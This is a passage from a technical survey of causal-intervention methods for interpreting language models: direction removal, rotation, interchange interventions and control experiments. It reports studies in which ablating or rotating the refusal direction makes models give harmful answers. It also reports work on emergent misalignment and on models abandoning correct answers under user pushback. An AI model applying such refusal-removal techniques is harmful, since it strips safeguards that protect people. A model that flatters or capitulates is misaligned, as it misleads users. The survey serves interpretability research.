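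Researchers subtract v everywhere to prevent the model from writing it again. Joad and colleagues do so before each attention block, between the attention block and the MLP, and after the MLP. This is a stronger test of whether v is necessary, but it cannot show which layers matter. It also assumes that v means the same thing throughout the network, although a vector estimated at layer 40 may encode something else at layer 5. Belrose and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating what to remove separately for each layer. They start at the first layer and work up, because each removal changes the activations that later layers produce.

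Foo and Lee (2026) tested layers both separately and together in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. An audio language model attaches a speech-processing front end to a text model that already refuses harmful requests. They wanted to know whether refusals of spoken requests depend on the front end or the text model. They used 588 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, converted to synthetic speech and covering 14 kinds of harm. They measured a refusal margin, which compares the logits of opening words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry", with those of opening words typical of compliance, such as "Sure".

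For each layer they computed a new difference of means, removed it at every token position and restored the original length. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose text model has 28 layers, the margin averaged 6.85 on harmful prompts from four kinds of harm that they had held out. The removals changed it as follows:

| Where they removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Output of the speech front end | −0.01 |
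| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Layers 8 to 15 together | −6.01 |

Removing a random direction at any single layer changed the margin by at most 0.02. At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but removing it there had almost no effect. One explanation is that later layers restored the signal, and that removing the direction from layers 8 to 15 prevented this. But that range includes layer 15, where removal alone has a large effect, so the joint result does not show whether later layers restored the signal. Removing the direction from layers 8 to 13 only would be a better test.

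Foo and Lee also checked whether they could undo the effect. Before ablating layer 16, they recorded how much of the direction was present at the last prompt token. They then ablated the layer and added that amount back at every position, which recovered 95% of the lost margin on average. Adding back a random direction's component recovered nothing. In the earlier example, the ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 5), and adding the direction back gives (3, 5). This nearly reverses the ablation at the last token, so some recovery is inevitable. The result is still informative because the ablation had removed a different amount at each position, yet adding back one amount per prompt was enough to repair it. The drop therefore came from losing the component along the direction, rather than from the change in length.

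The harmful prompts were ordinary commands, while the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the layer-16 direction using naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect of removing it shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. Directions computed between two groups of harmless prompts changed the margin by 0.47 on average, and one changed it by 1.89. Much of the original effect may therefore come from the prompts' form rather than their harmfulness, although layer 16 still mattered far more than layer 8.

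Lowering the margin did not always change the answer. Removing the direction at the selected layers lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in four models, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers was 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and 0% in DeSTA. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher margins, at 13.1 and 8.2, so the margin may still have favored refusal on many of their prompts.

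### Removal from all 80 layers of a larger model

Jalal-Kamali scored whole responses instead of a first token. The prompts asked Llama-3.3-70B for something mildly at odds with its values, such as a message with an unkind premise, and the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering in 42 of 100 cases. Jalal-Kamali split the prompts in half and computed a difference of means on one half, using the activations at layer 40 just before the response began. The next step was to remove that direction at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half. The halves then exchanged roles. A panel of language models classified the responses:

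| Clarifying questions, out of 50 responses | First half tested | Second half tested |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21 | 23 |
| Estimated direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

Removing the estimated direction changed 32 responses from a clarifying question to some other response, and only two the other way. The two halves gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result did not depend on a few unusual prompts. Removing a random direction altered the text of 42 responses in one half and 44 in the other, but hardly changed the number of clarifying questions. Because it altered the text, the random removal is a more convincing comparison than one that left every response identical. However, only one random direction was tested per half, and testing more would show how often a random removal changes the behaviour by chance.

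Jalal-Kamali also tried adding or subtracting a fixed amount of the direction at layer 40 alone. Without this change, the model asked a clarifying question in 40% of the 50 test responses. Adding 12 raised this to 86%, and subtracting 12 lowered it to 0%, whereas full removal had left 9 and 5 clarifying questions. The typical length of the whole residual stream at that layer was 12.1, so few activations can have had a component as large as 12 along the direction. Subtracting 12 must have made that component well below zero in most of them, which may be why it suppressed clarifying questions more completely than removing the direction did.

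## Rotating activations and swapping values within a subspace

Removing a direction sets an activation's component along it to zero. Rotation allows more varied changes, and researchers use it in two ways. They can rotate the activation itself, which changes its component along a direction but not its overall length. Or they can rotate only the coordinate axes that describe the activation, so that one coordinate measures the property under study. They can then swap that coordinate's value between two runs and leave the others unchanged.

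### Turning the activation

A rotation takes place in a plane. Let b₁ and b₂ be two unit vectors at right angles that span the plane, and let x = h·b₁ and y = h·b₂ be the amounts of each in the activation h. Rotating by an angle φ changes these amounts to

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

and leaves everything at right angles to the plane as it was. Take h = (3, 4), with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). A turn of 90° gives (−4, 3). A turn of 36.9° gives (0, 5), which is also the result of removing b₁ and restoring the length.

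A reflection takes less computation. Reflecting h across the hyperplane at right angles to a unit vector v gives

h′ = h − 2(h·v)v.

Reflection subtracts 2(h·v)v from the activation h, twice what removal subtracts. With v = (1, 0), reflection turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), which changes the sign of the component along v and keeps the length at 5.

The length matters because RMSNorm divides by it. Suppose the activation has a third entry of 12, making it (3, 4, 12) with a length of 13. Rotating the first two entries by 90° gives (−4, 3, 12), which also has length 13, so the third entry is unchanged after normalisation. Adding a fixed 20 to the first entry instead gives (23, 4, 12), which has a length of about 26, so the third entry's normalised value falls by about half. If that entry carried the column number in the determinant problem, the addition would have weakened it by accident.

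Specifying an edit as an angle also keeps its size comparable across layers. Residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length turns them less in later layers. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to one of length 10 turns it by 27°, but adding it to one of length 100 turns it by only 3°.

### Two methods and their results

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations just after each normalisation layer, where nothing would correct a change in length before the next block. They studied refusal in six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their first axis, b₁, is a difference of means between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The second is the main direction in which that estimate varies from layer to layer. They turn each activation to a chosen angle θ from b₁, whatever its angle was before:

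h′ = h − (xb₁ + yb₂) + r(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂), where r = √(x² + y²).

For (3, 4), a target of 0° gives (5, 0), 90° gives (0, 5) and 180° gives (−5, 0).

They tried target angles every 10° around the circle. As the angle increased, the models went from refusing to answering and back to refusing, though the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

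In a separate comparison, removing the direction barely changed how often three of the six models refused, while rotating to a tuned angle changed the behaviour in all six. Vu and Nguyen selected the direction by an automatic rule, so removal might also have worked with a better direction. But if removal fails and rotation past 90° succeeds, this is weak evidence that the direction caused the original behaviour, because rotating that far makes the component along b₁ negative, as subtracting too large a fixed amount does.

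The choice of plane affects how much a rotation changes besides the intended behavior. Vu and Nguyen measured the perplexity of the altered models' text, which is higher when the unaltered model finds the text less probable. For Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity was 2.6 without intervention and at most 2.7 at any angle in their fixed plane. It reached 33.5 when they used a different plane for each activation, containing the activation and the refusal direction. That plane includes whatever else the activation encodes, so rotating within it disturbs unrelated content. In the smallest Qwen model, even rotating in the fixed plane lowered scores on every benchmark at angles between about 160° and 280°.

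In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) choose the angle separately for each activation. At each of five layers, they train a linear probe to separate activations on true answers from those on false ones. If the probe classifies an activation as false, they reflect it across the probe's boundary. A small neural network then predicts an angle, and they rotate the original activation by that angle in the plane containing it and its reflection. In the example, the original (3, 4) and the reflection (−3, 4) are 73.7° apart. A predicted angle of 36.9° gives (0, 5), and one of 90° gives (−4, 3).

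They tested this on half of TruthfulQA, using multiple-choice questions with one correct option. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.8% in Llama 2 7B and from 36.4% to 52.3% in Llama 3 8B. In Mistral 7B it rose only from 54.3% to 55.0%, which is within the margin of error. In Llama 2, the rotation changed 28.9% of the answers from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong, while a fixed steering vector at high strength corrected 14.2% and made 20.1% wrong. The rotation raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 13.71 to 13.72.

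Reflection alone raised Llama 2's accuracy only to 30.1%, so moving the activations to the "true" side of the boundary was not enough. Nearly all the improvement depended on the predicted angles. The network that predicts these angles learned from true and false answers, so the method can correct errors without showing that the probe's direction caused them.

A sweep of angles is more informative about a cause than the best angle alone. It also covers more than removing the direction, which tests only one point in the sweep. Suppose b₁ is a candidate direction for the sign error. If the minus sign's lead over the plus sign falls steadily as the b₁ component shrinks, and is gone by 90°, the model probably depended on that direction. If the lead remains at 90° and disappears only at 150°, the rotation may have corrected the sign by pushing the model towards a plus.

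Rotation changes the component along b₂ as well as b₁, so a sweep has a confound that removing b₁ does not. For example, rotating (3, 4) to (0, 5) increases the b₂ component from 4 to 5. Repeating the sweep with the same b₁ and several different second axes can check whether b₂ is responsible for the effect.

### Swapping one coordinate

In an interchange intervention, a researcher copies part of the model's internal state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, then compares the output with a proposed algorithm's prediction.

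Suppose the algorithm for the determinant first finds whether the column number is odd or even, then writes plus for odd columns and minus for even ones. The base input concerns column 3 and the source input column 2. Changing the algorithm's intermediate value from odd to even changes its output from plus to minus. If some part of the model stores that value, replacing its activation with the one from the source input should have the same effect. As in causal scrubbing, a source with the same parity, such as column 1, should leave the output unchanged. When interventions on an algorithm's variables and on the matching parts of a network have the same effects, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

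The value may not occupy a whole head or neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a set of directions that stores it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, both set out the procedure:

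1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with an orthogonal matrix W, whose rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying an activation by W gives its coordinates along those rows.
3. Compute the coordinates of the base and source activations, and replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
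4. Convert the result back with the transpose of W, which reverses the rotation, and let the model finish its run.
5. Compare the model's output with the answer c that the algorithm gives after the same change.
6. Adjust W by gradient descent to make c more probable, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and repeat over many pairs.

If D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each coordinate to be swapped and 0 for the rest, then steps 3 and 4 amount to

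h_new = Wᵀ[(I − D)W h_base + D W h_source].

The training objective is to minimise the average of −log P(c | base input, h_new) over the pairs. If only one coordinate is swapped, along a row v of W, the formula reduces to

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

For example, let the rows of W be (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the base activation be (3, 4) and the source activation be (2, 1). Multiplying each activation by W gives the rotated coordinates (5, 0) for the base and (2, −1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2, 0), which converts back to (1.2, 1.6) in the original basis.

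Researchers evaluate W on new pairs by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's top answer matches the algorithm's. This score needs a baseline because a swap that does nothing can score 50% if the algorithm's answer stays the same for half of the pairs.

### A swap that opens an unused pathway

DAS selects directions for their effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a direction can have such an effect even if the model does not use it in either run. Take a model with two internal coordinates whose output equals the second. Its activation is (1, 0) on the base input and (−1, 0) on the source input, so it outputs 0 both times. Now swap along v = (1, 1)/√2. The amount of v is 1/√2 in the base run and −1/√2 in the source run, a difference of −√2, so

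h_new = (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

The output changes from 0 to −1, although the coordinate it depends on was 0 in both runs. The direction v combines two unrelated coordinates. The first is disconnected, so it differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, while the second is dormant, so it can affect the output but does not vary between the inputs. The swap changes the dormant coordinate by an amount set by the difference in the disconnected one.

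Keeping the length constant does not prevent the problem, since (1, 0) and (0, −1) both have length 1. Removing v instead of swapping along it also changes the output, to −0.5, because it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). A difference of means would have avoided the problem in this example, because it gives the direction (1, 0), and swapping or removing that direction leaves the output at 0. The risk is therefore greatest when an optimiser searches for the direction that changes the output most.

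Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The position signal that guides the name movers comes from heads in layers 7 and 8. They used DAS to train one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The MLP's output matrix converts the activations of 3,072 hidden neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of the neuron space cannot affect the MLP's output.

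They tested the directions on prompts with new names, objects and wording. Each swap came from a prompt with the names in the other order and should have made the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, a fall of 100% means that the right name's lead has gone:

| What they swapped | Average fall in the right name's lead | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
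| The part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly favored the right name, but swapping only its value along one direction removed nearly half of that name's lead. Discarding the part of the direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

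Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in the hidden neurons that changed the answer, with an even larger effect than with the trained weights. Random weights cannot contain a learned mechanism for the task. The researchers expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal as input, so its neurons vary with it, and its output matrix can write along the direction that later components read.

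They found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Swapping values along learned directions in the MLPs made the model give one landmark's location for another, but the effect vanished when they swapped only the readable part of those directions or the whole MLP activation.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a good description of what a network stores will include some of that variation.

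They illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. It turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The third activation carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a genuine direction. If x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, swapping along this direction changes the output from 1 to 5. The readable part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that vector raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect, so the test would reject the direction even though it is genuine.

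That figure depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the readable part to length one, as the swap formula requires, gives the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to increase the loss. The test still fails in this network because the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same readable part after rescaling, so it passes too. The readable part exposes a suspect direction only if that part stays nearly constant across ordinary inputs, as it does in the two-coordinate example.

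They also object to the experiments. The learned direction in the MLP flipped 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They cite a DAS study of the model Alpaca that reached about 85%. They add that reporting the fall in the lead as a percentage can make a trivial change look large. If the right name's probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead falls by half but the answer stays the same. But GPT-2's lead on this task is usually large, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

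The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger, because the experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may have learned only to return the source's answer and would probably fail on other facts.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, they measured an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also traced where the signal enters, and found accuracy of about 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% in the output of its attention block and 69% after the layer. A direction trained on any one head of that layer scored 0%, so the signal appears to be spread over several heads.

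Makelov and colleagues still disagree with Wu and colleagues about what an effect through a dormant pathway means. The MLP might contain two sets of directions that carry the signal and normally cancel, and a swap that changed only one set would then reveal real structure. Makelov and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports their view. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about latent causal structure. The dispute matters less when looking for the cause of a particular error, because a pathway that stayed inactive in the run with the error cannot have produced it.

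Several checks can detect a dormant pathway. One is to swap the whole component as well as the direction, and treat a much larger effect from the direction as a warning. Another is to find the part of the direction that can affect later components, and check whether activations along it differ between the original runs. A third is to repeat the search with random weights in the component, which shows how large an effect the optimiser can produce without a learned mechanism. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything written earlier at that position passes through it.

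### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses an orthogonal matrix, so it assumes that the model stores the variable in a linear subspace. Because some properties may have a more complicated encoding, a researcher might replace the matrix with a reversible nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, then for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some map makes every swap agree with the algorithm. Agreement is then no evidence that the network implements that algorithm.

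The proof needs four further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct, and for every possible output it must have an internal state that leads to that output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. Each internal state then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can work like a lookup table that sends each combination of swapped values to a state that produces the required answer.

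Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the John and Mary task. Their proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random, untrained weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which could not do the task even after training. Orthogonal matrices gave nearly perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own performance.

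An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control. If the same search succeeds on random weights, its success on the trained model is little evidence of what the model learned. Testing on pairs with new content is equally important. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear maps on names absent from the training pairs, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

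They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers can at least report accuracy at several levels of complexity, starting with single neurons and orthogonal matrices. For the sign error, a parity variable that uses one direction and transfers to new matrices would be much better evidence than one that needs an eight-layer network and works only on familiar problems.

### States outside the model's normal range

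Even a simple linear swap can put the model in an off-distribution state. Grant and colleagues show this with activations that fill a disc. If the disc is centred at the origin and has radius 5, then (5, 0) and (0, 5) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (5, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is 7.1 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that, with enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, because swapping coordinates between points in the box always gives another point in the box.

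They then measured the problem in language models for three interventions: moving activations along a difference of means, replacing them with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds an activation from a few learned features), and applying a variant of DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed more from ordinary activations than two samples of ordinary activations differed from each other.

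Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the unusual states these methods create make the results wrong. If the next matrix maps the unusual part of a state to zero, that part does not affect the matrix's output. Raising a coordinate from 2 to 7, a value it never takes on ordinary inputs, is also harmless if later layers respond only to whether the coordinate is positive. An unusual state is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, or changes behaviour that the experiment does not measure. Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions are among the harmful cases, because changing a state along a direction that never varies on ordinary inputs always makes the state unusual.

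To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a training term that keeps altered activations close to ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the altered activations less unusual without lowering interchange accuracy.

Without retraining anything, a study can still compare each altered state with a large sample of ordinary ones. The comparison should cover the directions that later components read, since a small departure there can matter more than a large one elsewhere. In the two-coordinate example, it would show that the second coordinate is always 0 in ordinary runs and −1 after the swap. The study can also keep only the pairs of runs whose altered states fall within the ordinary range. If swapping the column's parity still changes the sign in those pairs, an unusual state is a less likely explanation for the change.

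## Controls that separate a cause from general damage

Every intervention disturbs the model, and the disturbance can change an answer even when the altered part played no role in producing it. If the researcher selected only cases the model got wrong, a change can only correct the answer or replace it with another wrong one, whereas in cases the model got right, any change makes the answer wrong.

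Suppose a model writes the right sign in 800 of 1,000 problems, and an intervention reverses 20% of its signs at random. It repairs 40 of the 200 errors, so a researcher who tested only the errors might conclude that the ablated head had caused a fifth of them. But it also breaks 160 of the 800 correct signs, and accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. *HalluPrism* (2026), a study of when to intervene on models that process images and text, works out the general relationship. If a is the share of answers that were right to begin with, then

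change in accuracy = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate.

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.12. When a model is usually right, a rise in the break rate lowers accuracy more than an equal rise in the fix rate raises it.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of zeroing heads in three code-writing models. The researchers used 1,000 predictions that were originally right and 1,000 that were originally wrong, and counted repairs minus breakages. When the task was to predict the end of a line, zeroing a few well-chosen heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions. Zeroing several hundred made every right prediction wrong and repaired none. Because the two groups were the same size, the net count can overstate the benefit for a model that is usually right. For example, if the 271 came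 from a hypothetical 371 repairs and 100 breakages, the same intervention would slightly lower the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time.

A net gain can also hide a lot of damage. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied models that must choose whether to answer a request, call an outside tool, ask a question or decline. A classifier picked out inputs on which the model seemed likely to choose wrongly, and an added vector then pushed the model towards the right choice. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the classifier selected 200 wrong choices and 93 right ones:

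| Choice before | Choice after | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | A different wrong choice | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Right | Right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

The net gain was 55, but the intervention broke more than half of the right choices it was applied to. A random vector of the same length also had a net gain of 14. With 200 errors to repair and only 93 right choices to break, even a random change is likely to repair more than it breaks. In Mistral-7B, random vectors had an average net gain of 29, while the fitted vector gained only 12. A sign error is even easier to repair by accident, because a model that stops writing an incorrect minus will usually write a plus.

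### Matching the disturbance

A matched control applies the same intervention to a randomly chosen part. Each kind of control tests a different explanation for an effect that has nothing to do with the proposed cause:

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random heads, same number | Removing that many heads hurts any answer |
| Random heads from the same layers | Any heads at that depth would have the same effect |
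| Random direction, equal length | Any added vector of that size changes the answer |
| Random subspace, equal rank | Removing that many dimensions does the damage |
| Direction with equal activation | Removing that much of the activation does the damage |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting method gives an effective direction for any grouping |
| Unrelated task | The model needs the part for most of what it does |
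| Intervention that does nothing | The software changes the answer |

A random control set of heads needs to match the suspected heads in layer as well as number. In Huang's copying experiment, ablating random sets from the same layers as the selected heads did nearly twice as much damage as ablating random sets from anywhere in the model. If the suspected parts include MLP blocks, the control needs the same mixture of heads and MLP blocks.

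A random vector of equal length is a well-matched control only when the researcher adds a vector. Removing a random direction usually changes the activation much less than removing the direction being tested. In a residual stream with 5,120 entries, a random direction accounts for 0.02% of the activation's squared length on average. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that, across five sets of transformer representations, learned directions carried 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%. Removing a random direction may therefore have no effect because it removes so little.

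Random directions make a better control when they are drawn from a part of the space that the model uses heavily. *SteerCheck* (2026) does this with mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, then ablated the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning. For each input, the control removed other features active in the same direct answer, chosen so that the total vector removed had the same length. Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability substantially, while the control hardly changed it.

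Shuffling the labels tests the method that produced the direction. If the direction is the mean difference between matched pairs, the researcher randomly keeps or flips the sign of each pair's difference and averages again. This uses the same examples and calculation but should cancel whatever distinguishes the two groups. *SteerCheck* warns that the result can still point partly along the original direction. With 25 pairs, the random signs typically leave about a fifth of the shared difference.

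A control can also match an intervention's side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares fitted steering vectors with random vectors that changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. The fitted vectors shifted the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale. The random vectors had effects near zero, as did controls matched on length or fitted to shuffled labels. Each comparison used only 20 random vectors, so the paper reports the results for single settings as descriptive.

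Removing many random dimensions can do serious harm, as it did in the amnesic probing of BERT. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes removing up to 256 of the 768 dimensions in a layer of Pythia-160M. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, removing the dimensions identified by probes reduced performance by 71%, while removing random ones reduced it by 2.4%. On a bracket-matching task, removing random dimensions reduced performance by up to 42%. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing a few random dimensions did much more damage than removing the same number that encoded bracket depth.

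The comparison with a random subspace can also give different results in different settings of one experiment. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tests whether vectors that change a model's answers to a personality questionnaire still work after a subspace is removed. Removing a random subspace usually had almost no effect on the vectors, but in 6 of 42 combinations it weakened them as much as removing the subspace under study.

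### A random subspace the model hardly uses

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on identical responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations defined a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers.

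Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on reckless advice while removing this subspace from the residual stream. The removal stopped before testing, so the test measured what the model had learned without the subspace. The model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never after fine-tuning without the subspace. The rate was 27.5% when a random subspace of the same rank was removed at the same layers instead.

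The random removal had almost no effect, but it was a much smaller intervention. A random four-dimensional subspace of a stream with 5,120 entries holds only about 0.08% of the activation's squared length on average, while the persona subspace holds far more. The control therefore rules out the explanation that removing any four dimensions prevents misalignment, but not that removing any four heavily used dimensions would. Nadaf acknowledges this and did not run a control matched on usage. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and reused it in three training runs, so the results show how much training varied but not how much random subspaces vary.

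Removing the persona subspace might have damaged the model's usual role as an assistant, because the subspace overlaps with a direction linked to that role. Nadaf took out the overlap and repeated the training, and the misalignment rate was still 0%. However, the rate at which the model gave the reckless advice it was being trained to give also fell, from 90.2% to 0%. The same alignment score determines both rates, so the second drop is not independent evidence of damage. Still, the removal may have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character.

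The reverse experiment has a better-matched control. Nadaf added the subspace's main direction to the original model and, for comparison, a random vector of equal length. As the strength of the addition increased, the main direction produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers while nearly all the text remained coherent, and the random vector produced none at the same strengths. This is good evidence that the direction can cause misalignment, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning depends on that direction in particular.

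When testing the removal of a candidate direction v, a researcher can choose random control directions that are used about as much as v. This means measuring the average of (h·v)², where h is the residual-stream activation, and keeping only random directions with a similar average. Suitable directions are much easier to find when they are drawn from those along which activations vary most.

### Unrelated tasks and interventions that do nothing

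Ablating a component can have a larger effect than every random control even if the component has no special connection to the error. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every component's effect with two gradient-based methods and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples.

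They zeroed each circuit on 200 held-out examples. For most tasks this lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They then zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks and compared the drops. They did the same for circuits made of single MLP neurons:

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
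| Extra accuracy lost by zeroing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Each cell gives one figure per method. Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples of a task, but zeroing another task's circuit did about as much damage as zeroing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits found by one method all shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons were far more specific to their tasks but varied greatly between examples. Replacing activations with means instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

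Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. Researchers studying an error can look for the same pattern by checking whether ablating a suspected head changes the sign but leaves the model's products, sums and other algebra intact. The comparison tasks must also be ones the model can do, unlike the arithmetic in Huang's experiment.

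Software faults can be detected with interventions that should leave the output unchanged. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, ran four of these beside each real intervention when testing whether a model's internal difference between "next" and "previous" carries over from numbers to letters. They added a vector of zeros, passed the activation through untouched, replaced it with itself during the run, and replaced it with a saved copy of itself. If any of these changes the answer, some of the effect measured for the real intervention may come from the software. A hook that never runs would instead make a useless experiment look like a negative result, so Nadaf counted how often the hook ran and rejected any training run in which the count was zero.

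### The capitulation study

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that causes this in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568 and then received an objection. The four kinds of objection included simple doubt and the claim that an expert disagreed. They called a change from a right answer to a wrong one a flip.

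The candidate direction was the difference in means between flips and kept answers, computed within each question. It had to pass a validation test before it was ablated. For each question, the direction was fitted on the other questions and then used to score the held-out question's episodes. The scores had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen kept answer, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC also had to exceed the mean from 20 runs with shuffled labels by two standard deviations. Labels were shuffled only within questions so that a direction could not pass by separating easy questions from hard ones.

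No model below 7 billion parameters passed, and all three larger ones did. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer in two models that had passed and one that had failed. They measured flips on held-out questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation:

| Model | AUROC | Flips without ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
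|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

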